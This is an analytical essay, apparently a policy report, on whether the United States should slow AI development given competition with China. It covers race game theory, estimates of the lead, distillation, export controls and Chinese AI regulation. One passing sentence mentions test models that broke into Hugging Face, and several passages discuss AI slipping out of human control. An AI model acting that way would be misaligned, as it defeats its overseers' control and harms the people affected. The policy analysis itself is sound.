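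Two comparisons determine which game the countries are in. If the rival pauses, continuing is better only if p1 is below 10%. If the rival continues, pausing is better only if 440p2 − 380p1 is more than 60, so p2 has to be above about 18% when p1 is 5%, and above about 27% when p1 is 15%. The second comparison depends on how much danger the second racer adds. If p1 and p2 are equal, pausing alone is never better, even if both are 50%, just as halting was never better in the earlier calculation when it left the risk unchanged.

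*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, derives a general version of the first comparison. If winning gains W and a catastrophe loses D, both relative to a mutual pause, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the chance of catastrophe exceeds W/(W + D). This threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, as in the example above, where winning gains 50 points and a catastrophe loses 450. It is 50% if the two are equal. How bad it would be to lose the race affects whether a country should pause alone, but not the threshold, and therefore not whether a mutual pause can be stable.

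One reader replied that a leader might see winning as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. Such a leader would give W a much higher value and accept more risk.

### Racing to the Precipice: how competition makes developers less careful

In the oldest published model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), teams cannot pause. Each of n teams chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and has a random capability between 0 and µ. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. A successful AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0.

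Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en). If that figure is 1 or more, teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them increases. Safety rises with µ, because capability then matters more to who wins and teams gain less by lowering their safety.

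The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ = 2.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The paper finds that information can raise the danger. When every team knows every capability, the leader is only as careful as its lead allows, so it takes great risks if the runner-up is close. When nobody knows who is ahead, each team weighs the risk against its average chance of winning. In this model, it is never more dangerous for teams to know no capabilities than to know some or all of them. With low enmity and a small µ, though, it can be safer for every team to know all the capabilities than for each to know only its own.

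Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real developers were close to total ignorance, because nobody knew which methods would lead to advanced AI. Companies now publish test scores with most new models, so they know much more about who is ahead. Armstrong's model of the race also partly supports Amodei's claim that a lead lets a developer be more cautious, since the further ahead a leader with full information is, the more precautions it can take and still win.

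The model does not imply that rivals should hide everything from each other, because it concerns knowledge of a rival's capability and includes no agreement that a rival could keep or break. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that secrecy could also lead to war. AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so two governments may disagree about which is stronger, and each may expect to win.

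The model also cannot show whether a halt would be better than a race, because in every outcome some team builds the AI.

### How costly a catastrophe must be before states pause

Abraham and colleagues studied a race between two countries to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country either develops AGI at a baseline speed or accelerates by putting less effort into reducing risk. The first to develop it receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a probability x, below one half, of finishing first.

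A country that accelerates against a cautious rival gains an extra (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than c and a stag hunt if it is less. For example, if arriving first is worth 100, arriving second is worth 20 and x is 25%, the gain is 20, so the countries face a prisoner's dilemma whenever c is below 20.

The game cannot be Chicken in this model because c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Once one accelerates, the other adds no danger by accelerating too, so accelerating is always its better choice. The report acknowledges that the game would change if the second country's acceleration increased the risk.

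Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, allow losing control of AI to be much worse than losing the race. Their model has four variables:

- The capability gap between a frontrunner and a laggard.
- The winner's advantage, W. At W = 1 the loser gets nothing, and at W = 0 it does as well as the winner.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.
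- Technological uncertainty, σ.

Each state either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which the model treats as completely safe. Depending on the variables, the states end up in one of four regimes, which the paper calls worlds. In Preemption, both race. In Trust, each state prefers a mutual pause but will race if it expects the other to. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. In Safe Harmony, both pause. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the paper's formulas give the following results.

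| Capability gap | Cost of losing control, C | What happens | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 1.6 | Both race | Preemption |
| None | 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause or both race | Trust |
| None | Above 8.9 | Both pause | Safe Harmony |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Both race | Preemption |
| 0.2 | 1.4 to 3.6 | Frontrunner pauses, laggard races | Subversion |
| 0.2 | Above 3.6 | Both pause | Safe Harmony |

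With a gap of 0.2, the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice.

Pausing becomes easier to justify when winning matters less. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, two equal states can sustain a mutual pause once C reaches about 0.8 instead of 1.6. Aditya Sinha, writing in The New Indian Express, notes that President Trump's slogan about winning AI sets W at its maximum, which leaves the least room for an agreement. Greater uncertainty, σ, also makes a pause easier to justify. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their formulas somebody always wins, so σ measures how much luck decides the winner.

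Sinha calls Amodei's September essay a "Subversion document" because it assumes that China will not stop and asks for export controls to keep it behind. He says Subversion ends when the laggard comes to fear catastrophe more, not when it gets fewer chips. The formulas support this. Doubling the gap from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the C at which the laggard will pause from about 3.6 to 4.1, but it also cuts the laggard's chance of overtaking a paused frontrunner from 38% to 8%. Chip controls would therefore make the laggard's racing less dangerous without persuading it to stop.

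The case for pausing alone depends on the model's assumption that a paused state can still win. If one of two equal states pauses while the other races, the paused state has an 18% chance of winning, so "pausing" here is closer to slow, careful development than to a halt. If a paused state had no chance of winning, the risk would be 15% whether one state raced or both did, and a state facing a racing rival would always do better by racing. At parity, the model would still have Trust, where a mutual pause is stable, but not Safe Harmony.

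The 15% is also a judgement, although Sinha calls it a survey median. Roussel and colleagues chose it after noting that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5% and that 38% to 51% of surveyed AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes.

The paper, which has not been peer reviewed, says governments increasingly see a loss of control over AI as harmful. Its evidence includes warnings that researchers signed in 2023, a declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that year, and the official safety institutes that followed. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause. The model, however, depends on decision-makers' views, and President Trump has since compared such warnings to hoaxes.

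### The Manhattan Trap: the prize that makes racing dangerous

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that these assumptions make the race too dangerous.

A decisive advantage would have to defeat the other side's nuclear deterrent, so China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this if China did not understand the stakes, but then China would not be racing. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but a project that large would be hard to hide. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but then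 the race would be close and the United States would have no time to spare for safety. China could keep up by stealing the research, and if the United States prevented that, China would have more reason to attack.

If winning the race would give a state a decisive advantage, the risk of losing control of AI is also higher. Rivals would have time to catch up if AI improved gradually, so a decisive advantage requires a very fast jump in ability. A fast jump also leaves researchers little time to develop methods of control. Even if those methods worked, the few people who held the system could overpower the rest of their own country.

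Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. They argue that imperfect verification could be enough, since a state needs only some confidence that the other is cooperating. With their numbers it needs just over 11% confidence, compared with 54% in the worked example above. The general point is sound, but both sets of numbers are invented, so they are little guide to how much verification a real agreement would need.

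In one example, racing is rational for the United States. It sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. Because it regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as losing control, it builds. An agreement that lowered the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the decision.

Katzke and Futerman's argument works best against people who expect a sudden, decisive victory. Someone who expects AI to bring a series of smaller advantages could accept the whole argument and still want to stay ahead of China, an aim they distinguish from a race to superintelligence. The danger of a coup at home may also fail to deter a leader who expects to be the one in control.

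Other scholars doubt that superintelligence would break nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), to which Fearon also contributed, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating development could make relations between rivals more stable. Rendall and colleagues cite her among those who think AI could be less prone than human leaders to misjudge a crisis, but they are less confident themselves. AI systems learn partly from human data and can copy human biases, and an adversary may be able to manipulate them.

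If Fearon is right, a race is less likely to start a war, but winning it is also worth less.

### What two-player games leave out

Adding players can make a pause harder to sustain. If five developers would each pause with 85% probability, independently, the chance that all five pause is about 44%. In a stag hunt where one defector makes the pause fail, and each developer must be at least 54% confident of success to join, none would pause.

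Some of those developers are companies. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a population of competitors that could be companies or countries, and assumes that authorities can catch an unsafe one at any step of the race. That is closer to a race within a country, where a government can punish a company for cutting corners, because no authority can do the same to the United States and China. Companies also have different payoffs from states, since a company that pauses may lose its customers. The United States can act as a single player only if Congress can bind all its developers.

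Governments are not single players either. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces an election every four years and may prefer a policy with quick benefits. Their analysis also leaves out pacing, a third option between racing and pausing.

Real governments can change their policies every year, which can make cooperation easier. If the points in the prisoner's dilemma above were yearly results, a country could threaten to keep developing AI forever if the other broke the agreement once. The violator would gain 25 points that year and lose 54 in every later year. The threat would be enough to deter a violation if the chance of the game lasting another year was at least 32%. It would fail if the violation produced a lead that ended the contest. Abraham and colleagues therefore assume that AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. Cooperation is then easier when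 AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings good returns in the meantime.

The risk can also accumulate over several rounds. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which studies language models playing a simulated race, takes its benchmark from an earlier model by Domingos and Han. Cutting corners gives a higher payoff in any single round, but each unsafe choice makes it more likely that the winner will suffer a setback. When the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, the most common strategy is to cut corners every time. At 60%, it is to start by cutting corners and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it is to start safely and then copy. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative risks could create conditions for cooperation.

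Most of these models assume that both sides agree about the risk. Suppose instead that American leaders believe the stag-hunt probabilities and Chinese leaders believe the prisoner's-dilemma ones. The Chinese leaders will continue whatever the Americans do. If the Americans know this, they will continue too, because they estimate their payoff at −48 if they continue and −77 if they pause alone. If the Americans instead believe that pausing is always better, they will pause and China will not. An American campaign that convinced only American leaders of the danger could therefore lead to no pause, or to a pause by the United States alone.

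### How talk of a race can create one

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, argue that the language of a race can itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. The stag hunt shows how this could work. Suppose each government thinks the other is 70% likely to pause, so both are willing to pause. An American politician then says that China will never stop. American officials become less confident that China will pause, and Chinese officials conclude that the United States is preparing to race. If confidence falls below 54% on both sides, both continue, even though neither the value of winning nor the risk of catastrophe has changed. Each can then point to the other's behaviour as proof that it was right.

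In a prisoner's dilemma, talk of a race would make little difference because both countries would continue anyway. People who call such talk self-fulfilling are therefore assuming that a mutual pause would otherwise have been stable. Talk can also change which game people think they are in. A politician who exaggerates the value of winning, or dismisses the chance of catastrophe, makes continuing look better in every version of the example.

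Some evidence suggests that this has happened. In 2024 a congressional advisory commission recommended that the United States race to AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Rendall and colleagues say that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States but that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American talk could provoke the race it describes. But Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledge that the rhetoric also reflects real changes, such as China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI. It is hard to tell how much the talk has added to the existing rivalry.

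Chatham House (2023), a British foreign policy institute, lists the idea that AI development is a race between states among the entrenched assumptions that can lead to bad policy. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes a related point by imagining a chess tournament in which all the prizes are for checkers. However hard people play chess there, it is not a good way to win. Similarly, many people building AI quickly does not prove that speed is in their interest. The group also objects that people presume the other side will never slow down, and so use the race to justify giving up on coordination.

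More hopeful talk may not reverse the effect. In the stag hunt, a country that secretly plans to continue gets 25 points if its rival pauses and −48 if its rival continues. A country therefore has a reason to promise a pause whether or not it intends to keep the promise.

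## How large the lead is and what a slowdown would cost

Premise P2 of the race argument, that the rival will overtake us during our halt, depends on how far behind Chinese developers are and how fast they would advance without new American models to learn from.

### Measuring the lead

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 distinguishes two gaps. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. The forward-looking gap is how long China will take to match today's best American model. P2 concerns the forward-looking gap, but analysts usually publish the backward-looking one because it needs no forecast.

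Chinese AI models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, and the longest ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Epoch combines models' scores on many tests into a single index. For each day, it finds the last date on which the best American model scored no higher than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as equal. The gap therefore grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, and then drops, so the figure for a single day can be months away from the average.

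The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can hack. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from February. On simulated company networks, one of which takes 32 steps to break through, it got about as far as a model from November 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The study compares open and closed models rather than countries, though the leading open models are Chinese.

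In April 2026 two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did not match them. A newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 in a later test by AISI and its American counterpart but was still far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. So even if Chinese models match what American models could do a few months earlier, they can take longer than that to match what American models can do now.

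Other measures make the gap look smaller. The Next Web (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart in March. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The scores were 1,503 and 1,464, and on Arena's scale a 39-point difference means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Voters often cannot tell two good answers apart, so their votes are poor evidence of how the models compare on difficult work such as hacking.

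Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, estimated in September that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on the length of the tasks they can complete. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla found that this length doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 15 months.

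More recently, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap could instead grow to nine months, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers have made distillation harder. It puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points on one widely used index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47.

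Most of these estimates use release dates, which may understate the American lead. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 but released it in April 2025, and Epoch counts from April. ChinaTalk argues that American companies often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so it adds two months to the lead, a personal estimate. This would put Epoch's average at about nine months, the top of the six-to-nine-month range that David Sacks gave in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Sacks and his critics therefore disagree much less about the size of the lead than about what it allows the United States to do.

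### How Chinese developers gain from American ones

Distillation saves a follower the most expensive part of training. American companies now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Many of a model's attempts in this training fail, but a follower can collect a stronger model's successful answers and train on those. In one experiment, a small DeepSeek model's score on a maths test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model.

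Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that, by Anthropic's account, three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. In September Anthropic reported more than 180 million messages in five months from five companies. Alibaba accounted for 151 million of them in three months, according to 80,000 Hours. These counts all come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. But a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents also found that distillation had spread from research into industry, as reported in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

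Followers save in other ways too. ChinaTalk calls this "drafting", a cycling term for riding close behind the leader to face less wind. A Chinese company can buy training data a few months after an American one did, at a much lower price. It can also copy or steal methods that have already worked. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

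To make their models harder to copy, Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the models' full reasoning and look for systematic copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, and Hindustan Times reports that it may cost the company 5% to 7% of its revenue. But Chinese resellers still offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Hiding the reasoning also protects programming skills less than mathematical ones, because when a model repairs software on a customer's computer, the customer can record every edit and test, and a Chinese developer can train on that record.

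### Turning compute into months

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimated how far behind China would be without distillation. ChinaTalk describes the method:

- IFP estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad.
- From the way capabilities have grown with compute in the past, it calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months.
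- From limited evidence, including DeepSeek's distillation experiments, it estimates that distillation gives Chinese developers back about 6.5 months.

This leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to what analysts observe. A sixteenfold difference in compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. The 6.5 months that Chinese companies gain from distillation equal two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving them four times as many chips.

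Matching the observed gap only weakly supports IFP's account, because other combinations of causes would give the same total. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation is useful but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. If so, much of the 6.5 months may come from Chinese developers' own research.

The compute estimates also vary. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China, but that a leading American developer has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. On IFP's conversion, a 3.5-fold advantage is worth about six months, which would explain the whole gap without any distillation. How much Chinese developers rely on distillation matters for a slowdown, because after catching up they would keep the benefit of their own methods but would have no better models to copy.

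### What halving research compute would cost

If the United States limited its developers to half the research compute they would otherwise use, and China changed nothing, the American compute advantage would fall from 16-fold to eightfold. In IFP's method, each doubling of compute adds the same amount of progress however much a developer already has, so losing one doubling would shorten the lead by about 3.25 months.

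In general, a developer that keeps a share k of its compute loses 3.25 × log₂(1/k) months. The next table applies this formula to different cuts under two assumptions about copying. In the first, Chinese developers always gain 6.5 months, which fits the view that most of the gain attributed to copying comes from their own research. In the second, copying closes half of the gap that compute creates, so they gain less from it as that gap shrinks.

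| Research compute kept | Lead from compute alone | Lead left if China always gains 6.5 months | Lead left if copying closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 75% | 11.7 months | 5.2 months | 5.8 months |
| 50% | 9.8 months | 3.3 months | 4.9 months |
| 25% | 6.5 months | None | 3.3 months |
| 10% | 2.2 months | China leads by 4.3 months | 1.1 months |

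American developers could therefore halve their research compute and stay ahead on either assumption. If they cut it to a quarter, whether they stay ahead depends on why Chinese companies are doing so well.

These delays do not grow over time if the limit is a share of a growing total. A company held to half its planned compute would still expand every year, so it would stay about three months behind its original path. A fixed ceiling on compute would reduce the lead further each year as Chinese compute grew towards it.

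The result also depends on how many months of lead a doubling of compute provides. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, so a doubling provides 3.6 to 7.2 months. At 7.2 months, halving compute would erase the whole current lead. A logarithmic rule that fits past progress may also fail once AI systems do most of the research, because compute would then supply researchers as well as experiments.

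The same method gives a rough estimate for a complete halt. At their present pace, Chinese developers would match a frozen American frontier in about 6.5 months. They would then have no stronger models to copy, and on compute alone they are 13 months behind. But a company that has copied a model can keep improving it, so they would probably pass the frontier between 6.5 and 13 months into the halt. P2 is therefore probably false for a halt of three months and true for one of two years. It would also be true of the Sanders-Casar pause if the new department took more than about a year to open.

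If China overtook the United States during a halt, the United States would still have its chips and could use them to regain the lead. Being overtaken would do permanent damage only if China could do something decisive before then.

### Parrack's case that the US can afford pacing

Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar conclusion by estimating research speed. Developers with more compute can run more experiments in parallel and employ more AI researchers, but doubling the compute does not double the speed. He estimates that one American developer's 3.5-fold compute advantage makes its research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart's when their models are equally capable. That is close to the square root of 3.5. If research speed generally scales with the square root of compute, the American developer could halve its research compute and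 still work about 1.3 times as fast as its counterpart.

He adds that pacing may slow development less than it seems to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and more careful work might have avoided some of that delay. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knows how many such setbacks a slower OpenAI would have had.

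The United States could also use the compute it saved. If China spent half its compute on research and American developers together spent the same amount, Parrack calculates that the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left as China for running AI in business and the military. If four American companies each matched China's total research compute, the ratio would be 14.

Parrack raises three objections to his own argument: that China might pool its compute while the United States could not, that export controls might fail while the United States slowed down, and that the United States might lose its lead by accident.

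#### If China pools its compute

The Chinese government could order its companies to combine their chips, whereas antitrust law makes it hard for American companies to cooperate. If American compute is nine times China's and five companies share it equally, each has 1.8 times as much as the whole of China. But if each American company halved its research compute, it would have slightly less than a combined Chinese project could use. A 50% limit that seems safe if Chinese companies stay separate could therefore erase the American advantage if they combine.

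Pooling its chips would be expensive for China. Its companies use different kinds of chips in many places, including rented ones abroad, and they would have to stop serving customers to put all their chips into research. American officials would probably notice a project that large, and Congress could write the limit so that it rises if China pools its chips.

#### If export controls fail

The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, but its lead in the computing power each country uses is much smaller because Chinese companies also use American chips. They buy some legally, including more than a million graphics cards this year that fall just below the export limits. They smuggle others and rent the largest share, mainly in Malaysia and Singapore. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing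 power by the end of 2027.

On IFP's conversion, cutting off all of that supply would reduce Chinese compute to a third and add about five months to the American lead. Letting Chinese compute double would shorten the lead by 3.25 months, as much as halving American research compute would. Export policy and pacing therefore both change the size of the lead, and the months a government gained by closing the rental market could offset a substantial slowdown.

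Some supporters of the race argument want to relax the controls on chip exports. Sacks said that "every month counts", but as the White House's AI adviser he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That dependence could give the United States some influence later, but the extra compute would help them now, and Nvidia would profit from the sales. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor in whether China caught up (Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*).

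Enforcing the chip rules can work. When Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. On 16 November 2026, American officials said they would tighten the rules again. China is also trying to make its own chips, but AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that its main chipmaker, SMIC, will remain behind the leading edge in 2027 and 2028.

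#### If the US loses its lead by accident

A government that plans to give up three months of a 6.5-month lead by slowing down could find out too late that the lead was only three months. Analysts' estimates differ by that much. The government could reduce this risk by slowing in steps and measuring the gap after each one.

The United States could lose its lead faster through theft. A Chinese agency that stole the weights of the best American model would have that model the same day, however much more compute the United States had. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" while China can steal it, and says that companies are not on course to protect themselves from a hostile state. A slower pace would give companies time to improve their security, but this would help only if they used the time for that.

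A Chinese company could also discover a much more efficient way to train models. DeepSeek has already produced important methods of this kind, and AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* credits Chinese laboratories with leading the world in efficiency research. ChinaTalk doubts that they can overtake American companies this way, because companies with more compute can try more ideas and American companies also adopt Chinese methods. But a slowdown would remove some of those extra experiments, so a deeper slowdown would make this argument weaker.

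A discovery would also have to come from original research. The Chinese outlet LatePost reported that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, forbade the company's AI division to distil other companies' models, partly because copying could at best keep narrowing the gap and would make it hard to overtake competitors. If other Chinese companies did the same, they might fall further behind at first but become more dangerous rivals later.

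### How self-improvement would change the price

The estimates so far assume that AI progress continues at roughly its present speed. If AI systems took over much of the research and sped it up, a lead of the same length would represent a larger difference in ability. For example, if research in both countries became three times as fast, a 6.5-month lead would contain as much progress as about 20 months do today. Giving up 3.25 months of that lead would mean giving up nearly ten months of progress at today's speed.

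Compute would also matter more, because a country with more chips could run more AI systems as researchers. That is why Anthropic thinks the United States could turn a modest advantage into a lasting lead. Copying American models would also become more valuable to China. CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, warns that Chinese developers could lock in what they learn from those models just as AI begins to speed up AI research. It notes that MiniMax, a Chinese company, already claims that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training.

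The best argument against slowing down late is that a country that uses up its lead just before research accelerates could fall behind a rival that then pulls away. But that acceleration is also the main reason for slowing down, since it leaves people less time to catch a dangerous fault. Amodei proposes a speed limit on self-improvement for this stage. If the United States intends to use part of its lead for safety, it would lose less progress by doing so before research accelerates, though it would know less about the systems it was trying to make safe.

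### Release delays and limits on inputs

ChinaTalk compares release delays with limits on research inputs, such as compute or the use of AI to automate AI research. It predicts that the input limits would substantially reduce the American lead but not eliminate it, which is consistent with the table above.

A release delay gives up less of the American lead because Chinese developers also have to wait for new models to copy. Suppose copying puts them about six months ahead of where they would otherwise be, and American companies keep each model to themselves for an extra six months. Chinese developers would then be learning from models six months older than those they learn from now. They would fall further behind the models inside American companies, and the gap between released models would stay roughly the same after narrowing at first. If Chinese progress depends little on copying, the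 gap between released models would shrink, but American companies would still have their better models in-house.

Customers and investors would bear more of the cost. A company cannot charge for a model it has not released, and some users might switch to cheaper Chinese models. In August 2026, seven of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access hundreds of models, were open models built in China. But ChinaTalk argues that the revenue American companies lost would not necessarily go to Chinese ones. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours.

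Delaying a model's release also leaves important risks in place. The models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so a later release date would not have prevented the attack. Spies could steal an unreleased model as easily as a released one. And during the delay, a company can use the model in its own research to build the next one, which could be dangerous too.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

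Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next pretraining run is an example of voluntary pacing. Six weeks is about a fifth of a 6.5-month lead, but the national lead will probably shrink by less than that, because the company's smaller projects continue and OpenAI, Google and others have not promised to wait. If one of them builds the next best model on time, the country loses only the difference between that model and the one Anthropic would have built.

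For the same reason, the delay removes little risk from the industry as a whole. Anthropic had just released the top-ranked public model, so the delay mainly shows that a leading company can postpone its most important project without immediately losing its place. How much the delay set the company back will be easier to judge when the next models appear in 2027, though nobody will be able to observe what Anthropic would have released without it.

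### How large a lead would be enough

Qian found that people in Washington could not say how large a lead would be enough, and concluded that the obstacle was partly psychological. She argues that Americans see China doing well at something related to AI and decide that the United States cannot risk slowing down. She tests several of these supposed advantages and finds that most have little to do with frontier AI.

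Electricity is the most common example. Chhabra told the Senate that China added more than ten times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024. Qian accepts that China generates about twice as much electricity but says that Chinese developers lack advanced chips and memory, not power. Cheap electricity helps them run less efficient chips but cannot replace the advanced chips they lack.

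Chhabra also cites China's large supply of science and engineering graduates. Qian answers with a study in which 87 of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 still did in 2025. She adds that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Chinese text makes up only about 1.1% of the web, so developers in both countries start with much the same data.

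These points are convincing for a slowdown of a few months, when power stations and graduates could not change the balance much, but less so for one of five years, when China could build its own chip industry and put its electricity to use. Qian's argument is about the most capable models, and China could still gain by using weaker ones more widely in its factories.

A government could work out how long a lead it needs by deciding what the lead is for. If the main purpose is to let defenders repair software before attackers have equally capable models, the lead needs to last as long as the repairs take. Suppose, as an invented figure, that repairs take three months. With a lead of 6.5 months, the United States could then spend 3.5 months on safety, roughly the lead it would lose by halving its research compute. Other purposes, such as deterring an attack on Taiwan, might call for a longer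 lead. But once officials name a minimum, people can check whether the lead is above it, which they cannot do while the aim is a lead "as large as possible".

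## Whether China would slow down too, and how an agreement could be checked

A slowdown would shrink the United States' lead much less if China slowed down as well. Premise P1 of the race argument is that China would not. China regulates AI services more tightly than the United States does, although people who rely on P1 often picture Chinese companies working without rules. But as far as anyone outside the country knows, China does not limit the training of more capable models.

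### What China already regulates

Rules that took effect in August 2023 cover companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public. If a service could influence public opinion, as almost any chatbot could, the company must assess its security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under a technical standard for the assessment, the company keeps a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk and tests the model on at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Officials usually test the model themselves before they accept the registration. By the end of 2024 they had registered 302 services.

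This is closer to pre-market approval than anything American law requires of a chatbot. But the tests mostly concern political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial misconduct, and would not show whether a model could break out of a test environment. The 2023 rules also exempt AI that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public, such as a model used only for its own research.

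Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata. Rules on services that imitate human company took effect on 15 July 2026. A December 2025 draft required providers to step in when a user became emotionally dependent and to suggest a break after two continuous hours of use. Shortly before the final rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable humanlike custom agents.

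China has no general AI law yet. Beijing confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on one, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*.

No published Chinese rule caps the compute or the capability of a model in training. Officials could be giving companies private instructions, but there is little sign of it. Heads of Chinese AI laboratories said in July that the government was not even pressing them to stop publishing their models' weights, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of China's main annual AI conference.

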